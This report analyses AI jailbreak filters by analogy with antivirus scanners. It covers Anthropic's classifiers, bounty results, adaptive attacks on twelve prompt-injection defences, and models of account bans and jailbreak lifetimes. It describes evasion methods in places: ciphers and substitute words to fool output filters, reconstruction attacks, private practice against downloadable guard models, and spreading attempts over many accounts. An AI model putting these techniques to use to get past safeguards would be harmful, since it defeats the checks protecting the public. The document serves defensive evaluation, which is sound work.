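The output filter updates a score after every token (a word or part of a word) to predict whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the filter stops the answer. In a test with 10,000 attacks, the filter stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared in 1.17% of cases.

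Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom were active, and gave them ten forbidden questions. The top reward was $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports met the standard. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable as a product.

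None of the successful reports used the best-known universal jailbreaks, which leave the harmful purpose in plain view. Participants did better by rewording questions to sound innocent, or by asking for very long answers, which scored points with the automatic grader because of their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the weakest component was the grading rather than the filters. That is fair for the padded answers, which would be of little use to a real attacker, but an innocent-sounding question that draws a useful answer has successfully disguised its purpose.

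To see how much each safeguard contributed, they reran a sample of the participants' prompts. About 16% succeeded against a model without refusal training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding an output filter reduced it further to 0.5%, so the output filter stopped about three quarters of the prompts that got past the other safeguards. The rates were low even without filters, probably because participants had changed many questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful.

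The second version had smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds, and it covered only chemical weapons. The share of machine-generated jailbreak attempts that succeeded against Claude was 86% with refusal training alone and 4.4% with the filters. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Running the model took 23.7% more computation.

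Sharma and colleagues also set aside 5,681 attacks with disguises that were not in the filters' training data. The output filter did better on these than on familiar disguises, whereas input filters, especially small ones, tended to do worse. The paper gives two possible explanations. One is that a new disguise on the question doesn't make the answer unfamiliar, which is the reasoning behind generic decryption. The other is that many of the new disguises confused Claude, and its poor answers looked suspicious. If the second is right, the output filter would lose part of its advantage against a disguise that Claude understood well. All the filters compared in these experiments are language models, whether they read the question or the answer, so the results don't show how quickly a plain word list would fail.

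### Five days in public

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by these filters and get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The four shared $55,000 in prizes.

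The attackers' methods included ciphers that hid the answer from the output filter, harmless words substituted for the names of dangerous chemicals, role-play and prompt injection. The ciphers and substitute words fit the prediction, since attackers facing a filter that read the answer began to disguise it.

The five days are a poor estimate of how long such a filter would last in a product. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would find much harder to determine. On the other hand, Anthropic left the filters unchanged for the whole week, while in practice it could update them after the first successful attack.

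### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two classes of attack that beat the first system. Reconstruction attacks scatter a forbidden request through a longer harmless text and have the model reassemble it. Output obfuscation gets the model to answer in substitute words or metaphors, some of which make sense only to someone who has seen the question. In those cases, a filter that reads only the answer lacks something it needs to decode the content, like an emulator with the wrong processor.

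Language models make more mistakes when they work with text disguised in these ways. Polymorphic viruses avoid this problem because the processor decrypts them perfectly. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. They inferred from the large difference that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less. More capable models may also make fewer mistakes with the existing disguises.

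Their solution is an exchange classifier, a filter that processes the answer together with the question and updates its classification as the answer gets longer. It needed no special training, because the existing type of input filter also worked when given the answer. They then built two versions that need less compute and offered bounties for breaking each system. In the table, an attack is a serious break if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer.

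| System | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Serious breaks | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

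The exchange classifier had about half as many serious breaks per attempt as the separate filters, but it had only two breaks, so the difference could easily be luck. If both systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. Together, the three systems that read the whole exchange had 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters. Chance alone would produce that result less than one time in 20. This calculation is rough because it treats attempts as independent and because the bounties and questions changed between rounds.

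Participants also took longer to break the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the separate filters got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier achieved this, and it took 100 hours.

Like emulation, the better method required more computation, and Anthropic reduced the amount as antivirus vendors had, by running a quick test first. In the third system, a small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier can have a high false alarm rate because it doesn't block anything itself. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for this system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

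The fourth system starts with a linear probe, which reads the activations of the main model, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. The probe calculates

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Averaging over neighbouring tokens prevents one odd word from triggering an alarm. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

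A probe is probably the closest equivalent to scanning a virus in memory. The model has to work out what a disguised request means, and the probe reads the activations it produces while doing so. This works only if a weighted sum of those activations can detect the meaning, and the results suggest that it often can. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4%, almost as low as for a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than either alone. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

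In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of their scores to decide whether to refuse. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious break, which took 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak. In a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper, but in their own tests the separate filters refused only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of the drop.

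A company that sells filters for other companies' models usually can't use probes, but it can offer an exchange classifier if the customer sends it both the question and the answer.

### Safeguards in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. An outside tester sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent universal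 jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

Within a month, a jailbreak technique had led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the model returned with a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. Like a signature's detection rate on the virus it came from, this figure measures performance against a known attack and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block the next technique.

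At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, whether or not they were harmful, so an attacker had to disguise the subject as well as the purpose. The rule also inconvenienced many researchers, and by August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Virology and toxicology remained off limits. Test results from June may not apply to the new, narrower biology filters.

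OpenAI has also started to use the model's internal state, adding activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 to detect cyberattacks. For GPT-6 Astra, it concentrated on refusal training and on safeguards that consider several conversations together. OpenAI's system card describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of steps. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures measure the model's own refusals, so they don't show whether the filters improved.

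### Where the parallel breaks

Ransomware encrypts files on any computer that runs it, no matter who owns it, but the effect of a text depends on who reads it. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability is useful for designing gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. An output filter can't determine which use the reader intends from such an answer, even if it checks every word.

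Sharma and colleagues had a version of this problem with their grader, which compared each answer with a list of points from an unguarded model's answer. It sometimes failed to distinguish general knowledge from instructions that someone could act on. To estimate the effect on actual harm, they had to make assumptions about the attacker. Their example is a project in which every step must succeed. The attacker completes a step with a probability of 95% after a fully detailed answer and 50% after one with half the detail. They assume that the attacker gets full detail for 60% of the steps, like the most successful bounty participant, and half the detail for the rest. The chance of completing a step is then

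0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing a 20-step project is 0.77<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.5%, compared with 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, with an unguarded model. A filter that lets through a lot of information could therefore still prevent most such projects. But an expert might not need the model for most of the steps, and a beginner might repeat a step that failed. Sharma and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration.

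Because the text alone doesn't settle the question, companies also consider who is asking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, describes the same arrangement. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has stricter safeguards for accounts that it considers high-risk. Antivirus scanners rarely have to distinguish between users, although remote-control software can be normal on a technician's computer and suspicious on someone else's.

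The parallel is closer when a model acts as an agent, because forwarding an invoice to an outside address does the same harm however the attacker worded the hidden instruction. A filter that checks each action before the agent takes it should therefore stay effective against prompt injection longer than one that searches web pages and emails for suspicious wording. The attacker also has less opportunity to disguise the result, because the email program needs a real address to send anything. But the filter still has to judge the contents of messages to permitted addresses.

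## What attackers gain by practising against the detector

An attacker can often find out whether a disguise works before relying on it. A malware author can buy the scanner that the intended victims use, install it on a computer with no internet connection so that the vendor never sees the failures, and scan one variant after another until one passes. A high detection rate makes the search longer but doesn't prevent it. If the scanner catches 99% of the variants that a mutation engine produces, the author needs 100 scans on average to find one that it misses, and at 99.9% the average is 1,000. A computer can run either number of scans in a day. The victims then receive only the variant that passed, so the scanner's detection rate on the malware they receive may be close to zero until the vendor responds.

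### Criminal services for testing malware

Victims use different scanners, and buying and updating dozens of products is tedious, so criminals set up services that did this for them. One of the largest, Scan4you, charged customers to check whether antivirus products would detect their files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* (2018), the service started in 2009 or earlier and had at least thousands of users. One customer tested malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States and cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer, the developer of the Citadel malware toolkit, connected it to Scan4you so that Citadel's users could test files without visiting the website. Citadel infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud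 losses.

Legitimate websites also check files with many scanners at once, but they share the files with antivirus vendors and tell their users so. A malware author who practises there gives the vendors a sample of each attempt. Scan4you promised its customers it would share nothing. Since scanning was available elsewhere, this secrecy was probably much of what customers were paying for.

Researchers at the antivirus company Trend Micro began studying Scan4you in 2012 and passed some of their findings to the FBI. The service went offline in May 2017, after police in Latvia arrested its two main suspects. A jury in Virginia convicted one of them, Ruslans Bondars, in May 2018. The judge found that the losses came to $20.5 billion and sentenced Bondars to 14 years in prison.

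Other services continued to meet the demand. On May 27, 2025, American authorities, working with the Dutch and Finnish police, seized four domains that offered such testing and "crypting", using software to make malware hard for scanners to detect. One of the domains belonged to AVCheck, which the Dutch police described as one of the largest services of its kind, according to the news site The Record. A criminal with access to both testing and crypting could disguise a file, test it, and disguise it again if a scanner caught it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (2025) reports that investigators made undercover purchases from the sites and found links to known ransomware groups.

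### Attempts and feedback

How much an attacker gains from practice depends on the number of attempts and how much each one reveals. Suppose only one of the million versions of the earlier decryption routine, which has six features with ten forms each, gets past the scanner. If the scanner reports only "detected" or "clean", the attacker may have to try all million. If it also shows a suspicion score, and each correct choice lowers the score, the attacker can try the ten forms of one feature, keep the best, and move on to the next. That takes at most 6 × 10 = 60 scans. Real scores rarely fall so predictably, but even a rough score can save an attacker a lot of work.

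The antivirus record therefore predicts that a good result on a static test (a fixed set of attacks that were not designed against the product) is weak evidence that a language model filter will stop an adaptive attacker, who observes its responses and changes the attack accordingly. The prediction would be wrong if filters that do well on static tests also held up against attackers who can try many times and learn from the responses.

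OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a score on a fixed set of attacks can depend on which model the attacks were written for. OpenAI had attacker models write jailbreaks against its past models, then ran the same prompts on old and new models with the filters switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol safely refused 5.8% of the prompts in the high-risk biology category, and its successor, Astra, refused 97.3%. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not contributed to that training, so some of the improvement is probably real. But Sol's score is so low partly because the prompts were written to beat models like it, and real attackers will write prompts to beat Astra.

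OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injection attempts by an automated attacker, compared with 96.23% before. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (resistance rate)<sup>n</sup>

Over 100 attempts, this gives the attacker about a 98% chance of success at the old rate and 19% at the new one. The improvement is large, but 1,000 attempts would raise the chance against Astra to 88%. Some injections probably never work and others work nearly every time, so the true figures could be quite different. For jailbreaks, OpenAI now runs a test that accounts for repeated attempts. The attackers in this test adjust to the model's answers, and the model passes at n attempts only if it withstands all of them.

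### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the prediction. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere designed attacks on each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

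Most of their automated attacks worked like the malware author's practice sessions. A program proposed attacks, tried them on the defended model, scored the results, and used the scores to propose better ones. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising attacks in each round. In another, reinforcement learning also trained the language model to write better attacks. A third used the defended model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text, but the researchers considered this method unreliable. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

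The table gives the highest success rate that they report for an automated attack on each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
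| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Separate filter | above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate filter | above 90% |
| Model Armor | Separate filter, sold by Google | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | every case |
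| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use email and other tools, and MetaSecAlign a reported 2%. When the attacks changed, all three defences became almost useless. Data Sentinel's developers had tested it against some adaptive attacks and found that it missed almost nothing. Even an adaptive test is apparently not enough if the attacker doesn't try very hard.

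Of the defences tested, the four filters are the most similar to the products in this report. Protect AI's detector dates from 2024, before Palo Alto Networks bought the company. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office messages and did not openly tell the model to ignore its user. Nasr and colleagues argue that a filter could not have caught these without flagging many more harmless messages, and the filters already had higher false positive rates than the other defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

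The conditions favoured the attackers. After each attempt, the search program received the filter's verdict and its confidence score, and a commercial product need not reveal that score. The researchers also set no limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A buyer therefore can't tell from a 90% success rate whether an attacker would need fifty attempts or fifty thousand. A buyer also can't use the table to rank the defences, because the tests differed, so PIGuard's 71% is weak evidence that it is better than the other filters. All but one of the filters were small classifiers of an older type, and the study didn't include the larger ones that Anthropic uses to protect Claude.

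An attack designed without any knowledge of the MELON defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one designed with full knowledge of how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the design secret would have stopped some attacks, but not most of them.

Human participants succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, despite having only limited information and feedback, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. But real filters also face many attackers at once, and one success may be enough if the attacker shares it.

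### Hours of expert work

A company that runs a filter needs to know how much effort it takes an attacker to get past it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this in hours. Its staff pose as attackers and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. In these tests, a universal jailbreak must get answers to a range of forbidden requests, and the answers must be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

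AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak for requests related to biological weapons took 10 minutes on the older model and more than 7 hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

The factor of 40 arises partly because the tester could use a public jailbreak on the older model but had to develop a new one for the newer model. Blocking public jailbreaks is valuable, since most people who misuse a model probably can't develop their own, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours. But if somebody publishes a jailbreak for the newer model, the time could fall to minutes again.

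The time needed to jailbreak a model also varies widely between types of request and between companies. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on these tests at AISI, said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Davies attributes the progress to companies' investment in safeguards, not to more intelligent models. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

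In the spring of 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model works as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. That summer, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

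These times suggest that safeguards against cyberattacks have improved since the days when requests outside biology took ten minutes, but not that they are still improving. The times are hard to compare, partly because the GPT-5.6 testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, the monitoring model's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. Real attackers can see none of this and would probably need longer. The testers have also had years of practice. Davies, who calls time a "pretty rough metric", says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever the defenders make progress, so the hours needed could stay constant even as defences improve. An hour of an expert's time may also achieve much more with an automated tool such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI announced in February 2026 and which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

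OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU hours. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark under the best jailbreak the search found, and 83.6% without it. Attackers therefore don't necessarily lose much of the model's ability, although they did with the disguises that Anthropic tested on Claude Opus 4. With blocking on, the model at first solved 10% of the tasks under the jailbreak, and none after OpenAI adjusted the safeguards. The drop to zero applies only to a jailbreak that OpenAI already had. AISI's experts found others, which fits the finding by Nasr and colleagues that people still succeed where automated searches fail.

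Astra, released in September 2026, may be harder to break. Four private companies tested its safeguards for OpenAI, were told which layer had blocked each attempt, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's internal searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it took measures against them. The card's section on jailbreak testing contains no result from AISI, so Astra can't be placed on the same scale of hours. The series may not continue, either. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the two companies would not give AISI their new models to test.

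### When the defender can watch

AISI's testers had permission to keep trying, which an ordinary attacker on a hosted service doesn't have. The main difference between language model filters and antivirus scanners is that a malware author practises on a private copy of the scanner, while someone trying to jailbreak Claude or ChatGPT has to send every attempt to the company's servers. The company can record each attempt, connect it with earlier ones and close the account.

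According to OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra, an account that reaches a certain level of risk in the monitoring systems may go to a more thorough automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter filters, withdraw some of the model's abilities, or ban the user. Firms that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole firm. The thresholds vary by product and change over time.

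A simple model shows how much protection bans could provide. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, that the company flags it with probability f, and that otherwise nothing happens. The company bans the account after b flags. Attempts with no result make no difference to the outcome, so we can ignore them. Among the rest, the probability that the next one is a flag is f/(s + f). The attacker gets banned without success only if b flags come in a row, so

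P(success before the ban) = 1 − (f / (s + f))<sup>b</sup>

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds (s = 0.001), the company flags one in five (f = 0.2), and it bans users after ten flags (b = 10), the attacker's chance is

1 − (0.2 / 0.201)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 4.9%

An account lasts for about 50 attempts. Without bans, the attacker could continue on one account and would almost certainly succeed in the end, so here the ban does far more than the filter alone. But attackers can open or buy more accounts. With fifty of them, the chance of at least one success is

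1 − (1 − 0.049)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%

When s is much smaller than f, the chance per account is roughly b × s/f. Banning after five flags instead of ten would therefore halve that chance, but it would also ban more harmless users flagged by mistake. Making accounts harder to obtain helps without banning more harmless users, although identity checks inconvenience everyone who signs up.

These numbers are invented, and the model has several assumptions that matter:

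- The attacker learns nothing between attempts. In reality people learn from each refusal, which raises s and lowers f. Nasr and colleagues' attacks depended entirely on such learning.
- The company learns nothing either. It doesn't improve the filter after seeing the attempts, and it doesn't notice when fifty accounts with similar requests belong to the same person. If it could link the accounts, the later ones might not survive for long.
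- The chances stay the same as the flags add up. OpenAI sets Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it considers high-risk, so s should fall after the first few flags.
- One success is enough. OpenAI argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated help with many steps, so that getting past one layer once is less of a concern.

The last assumption matters less if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak. With the numbers above, finding one would take about 20 accounts on average. Suppose the attacker then needs 100 answers and the company still flags and blocks one request in five. The attacker would need about 125 requests and get 25 flags, which would use up only three more accounts. Bans are therefore better at interrupting the search for a jailbreak than its use, unless the company also finds the jailbreak through the flags.

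OpenAI's description of the threats to Astra includes attackers who try repeatedly or split harmful work between sessions and accounts, and criminals who take over trusted users' accounts. These accounts may be more valuable than new ones because they have looser safeguards.

### Filters that anyone can download

Some guard models have public weights, so anyone can download them and run them privately. As with a shipped antivirus scanner, an attacker can practise on such a model as often as they like without being observed. They can also see the exact score the model gives each attempt. A request that passes in private should also pass a company's chatbot filter if the company uses the same guard model with the same settings.

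The attacker still has to get past the main model, which may need practice on the company's servers. But the private work makes that practice much less conspicuous. In the ban model, suppose that it reduces the share of flagged attempts from one in five to one in 100 and leaves the chance of success unchanged. The chance of success before the ban rises from about 5% to

1 − (0.01 / 0.011)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 61%

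for a single account.

A company can make practice less useful by retraining a public guard model on its own data, or by keeping secret which model it uses. It is hard to say how much this helps. An attack that works on one model often works at least partly on a similar one, and the attack on MELON did well even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. OpenAI describes the monitor that makes the final decision to block a response as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, its publicly released guard model. Attackers may be able to learn something about the monitor by practising on gpt-oss-safeguard, although they still could not practise on the main model or the faster classifiers this way.

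Filters sold as an online service are somewhere in between. The seller sees every attempt, but an attacker can subscribe as a customer, and legitimate customers have good reason to test a filter with attacks before buying it. The seller might struggle to tell an attacker's practice from a careful evaluation.

When the main model has public weights, the attacker doesn't need to practise. AISI points out that anyone who runs such a model can switch off the filters around it and cheaply remove the refusals its developers trained into it. The developers also can't repair a weakness in copies people have already downloaded. A filter helps with these models only when someone other than the attacker runs them, such as a firm that offers one to its customers.

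Practising in private probably helps prompt injection attackers most, because they otherwise get very little feedback. They can get it before the attack by testing against a downloaded guard model and an assistant built to resemble the victim's. Banning accounts offers little protection here, because the flagged account belongs to the victim.

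## How fast defenders learn of new attacks and respond

Malware tested against its victims' scanners will get past them at first, and the damage depends largely on how long the scanners keep missing it. The antivirus vendor has to obtain a copy, recognise it as malicious, and write and deliver a detection to customers. A company that filters a language model must do similar work when somebody finds a new jailbreak, though it can do some of it much faster.

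### From the first victim to an updated scanner

Suppose new ransomware arrives as an email attachment at a small accounting firm, and the firm's scanner lets it through. The antivirus vendor's first sample might come from the firm, from another customer whose scanner flagged the file as suspicious, from a decoy computer the vendor left exposed, or from a competitor. If the attacker sends the file to only a few victims, getting a sample may take longer than the rest of the vendor's response.

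The sample then joins a queue. AV-TEST counted 5.5 million new samples in 2007, about 15,000 a day, so software has to sort most of them and leave only the difficult ones to analysts. Writing the detection can be quick. By the 1990s, generic decryption had cut the work on a new polymorphic virus to minutes or hours. Before shipping a signature, the vendor should check it against a large collection of harmless files, because a signature that matches part of Windows could do more damage than the malware. Customers get the protection when their computers download the update, which could be days later for a laptop that has been switched off.

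Some malware goes unrecognised for much longer. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that antivirus verdicts become stable only after about a year, and that scanners sometimes start to flag files they had earlier passed. The slowest verdicts take about a year to settle, so the typical customer probably waits much less for detection.

### Testing a scanner on later malware

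A retrospective test measures how well a scanner protects its users before the vendor has seen the malware. The tester stops updating the scanner on a certain date and tries it on malware that first appeared afterwards. The scanner can catch this malware only through heuristics, emulation or signatures general enough to cover new variants. If an up-to-date scanner is tested on month-old malware, the result depends on both this ability and the speed of the vendor's updates. However, a scanner without updates usually does worse than a customer's, which keeps receiving them.

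Pendlebury and colleagues ran this kind of test on three detectors from academic research. They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They trained each detector on the apps from 2014 and tested it on those from 2015 and 2016. DREBIN computes a weighted sum of features of an app's code. MaMaDroid uses information about which functions tend to call which others. The third detector is a neural network that uses the same features as DREBIN.

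The study reports the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged apps that really are malware, with recall (R), the share of malware that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1. The table compares the usual academic method, which splits the apps into training and test sets at random, with training on older apps and testing on newer ones.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
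|---|---:|---:|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Same, adding labels for the 1% most uncertain apps each month | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Same, retraining on all apps each month | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Without retraining, DREBIN missed about half of the malware in an average month and MaMaDroid about 80%. Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets hides this because malware comes in families of similar programs. If a family has fifty variants, some will almost certainly end up in the training set, and the detector can recognise the others by their resemblance. In actual use, the first variant of a new family arrives before the detector has been trained on any of the others.

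The random splits also gave a misleading ranking. MaMaDroid had the best published score of the three, up to 0.99, in a test where 86% of the apps were malware, but it did worst in the realistic test. The neural network did best over the two years, with an average of 0.64, although DREBIN beat it for the first few months. A buyer who plans frequent updates might therefore choose a different detector from a buyer who plans few.

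Retraining helped a lot, but even the fully retrained detectors scored lower than they had on the random split. Retraining also requires somebody to label the new apps. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day by hand. At that rate, the 709 labels for the 1% option would take about nine days, spread over the two years of the test. Labelling all 71,988 apps would take 900 days, longer than the test lasted.

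These are old academic detectors, and a commercial scanner combines many methods, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current products. The decay came from ordinary change in apps and malware. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as a worst case of the same problem, which suggests that a detector could decay faster if attackers practise against it.

### Shared samples and copied verdicts

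Antivirus vendors get malware samples sooner by sharing them, partly through VirusTotal, a website that scans each uploaded file with many vendors' products. One victim's upload can help protect every vendor's customers. But the site also shows which vendors have flagged each file. A vendor with thousands of files to review might flag whatever its competitors flag, and would then copy their mistakes too.

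If antivirus vendors copy each other's verdicts, agreement between their scanners is less informative. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four scanners on VirusTotal had flagged it and as harmless if none had, and they excluded apps flagged by one to three. This is reasonable if the vendors judge files independently, but if three vendors have copied the fourth, the four verdicts provide no more evidence than one.

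Developers of language model filters have a similar problem when they use one model's judgements to train or grade another. If the first model wrongly labels a chemistry student's question as an attack, the new filter may learn the same error, and a test graded by the first model won't reveal it.

### How long a jailbreak survives

The antivirus record suggests that a filter's protection depends as much on how long a working jailbreak survives as on how many attacks the filter misses at first. A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose that people find new universal jailbreaks at random times, on average λ times a year, and that each works for T days before the company blocks it. At any given moment, the average number of working jailbreaks is λT/365. If the discoveries are independent, the number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives a probability of exp(−λT/365) that there are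 none. The share of the time when at least one works is therefore

1 − exp(−λT/365)

If 12 new jailbreaks appear a year and a company takes 14 days to block each, at least one works 37% of the time. If the company takes only two days, the share falls to 6%. The share depends only on the rate of new jailbreaks multiplied by the time taken to block each, so halving the blocking time reduces it as much as halving the number of new jailbreaks.

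When T varies between jailbreaks, the formula uses the average, which a single long-lived jailbreak can dominate. Suppose the company blocks 11 of the 12 jailbreaks two days after each appears, but a criminal keeps the twelfth secret and uses it for 200 days. The total is 11 × 2 + 200 = 222 jailbreak-days a year, and at least one jailbreak works about 46% of the time. Fewer people can use the secret jailbreak than one on a public forum, but they may be more dangerous. The formula also assumes that blocking one jailbreak doesn't lead attackers to a slightly different one. AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests that it often does, in which case blocking each jailbreak quickly matters less than fixing the weakness behind it.

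A laboratory that hosts its own model can reduce T more easily than an antivirus vendor, because it receives every attack itself and can protect all users at once by updating the filter. It still has to find the successful attacks among a huge number of ordinary conversations, and it can only search those it has kept. Anthropic began requiring customer data to be retained for 30 days with Fable 5, partly for research on jailbreaks, and acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy had real downsides with customers. A company that sells a filter for other firms to run on their own servers is more like an antivirus vendor, because it may see none of the attacks and its customers have to install the updates.

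### Learning from a single example

Experiments suggest that a company can retrain a filter quickly once it has an example of a new jailbreak. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six kinds of jailbreak, three models that are now old, and a guard model that read the requests. Their best method worked as follows:

1. The defender observes one successful jailbreak of a given kind.
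2. A language model summarises how it works and writes up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The defender trains the filter on the imitations, together with harmless requests.
4. The defender adjusts the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it was before.

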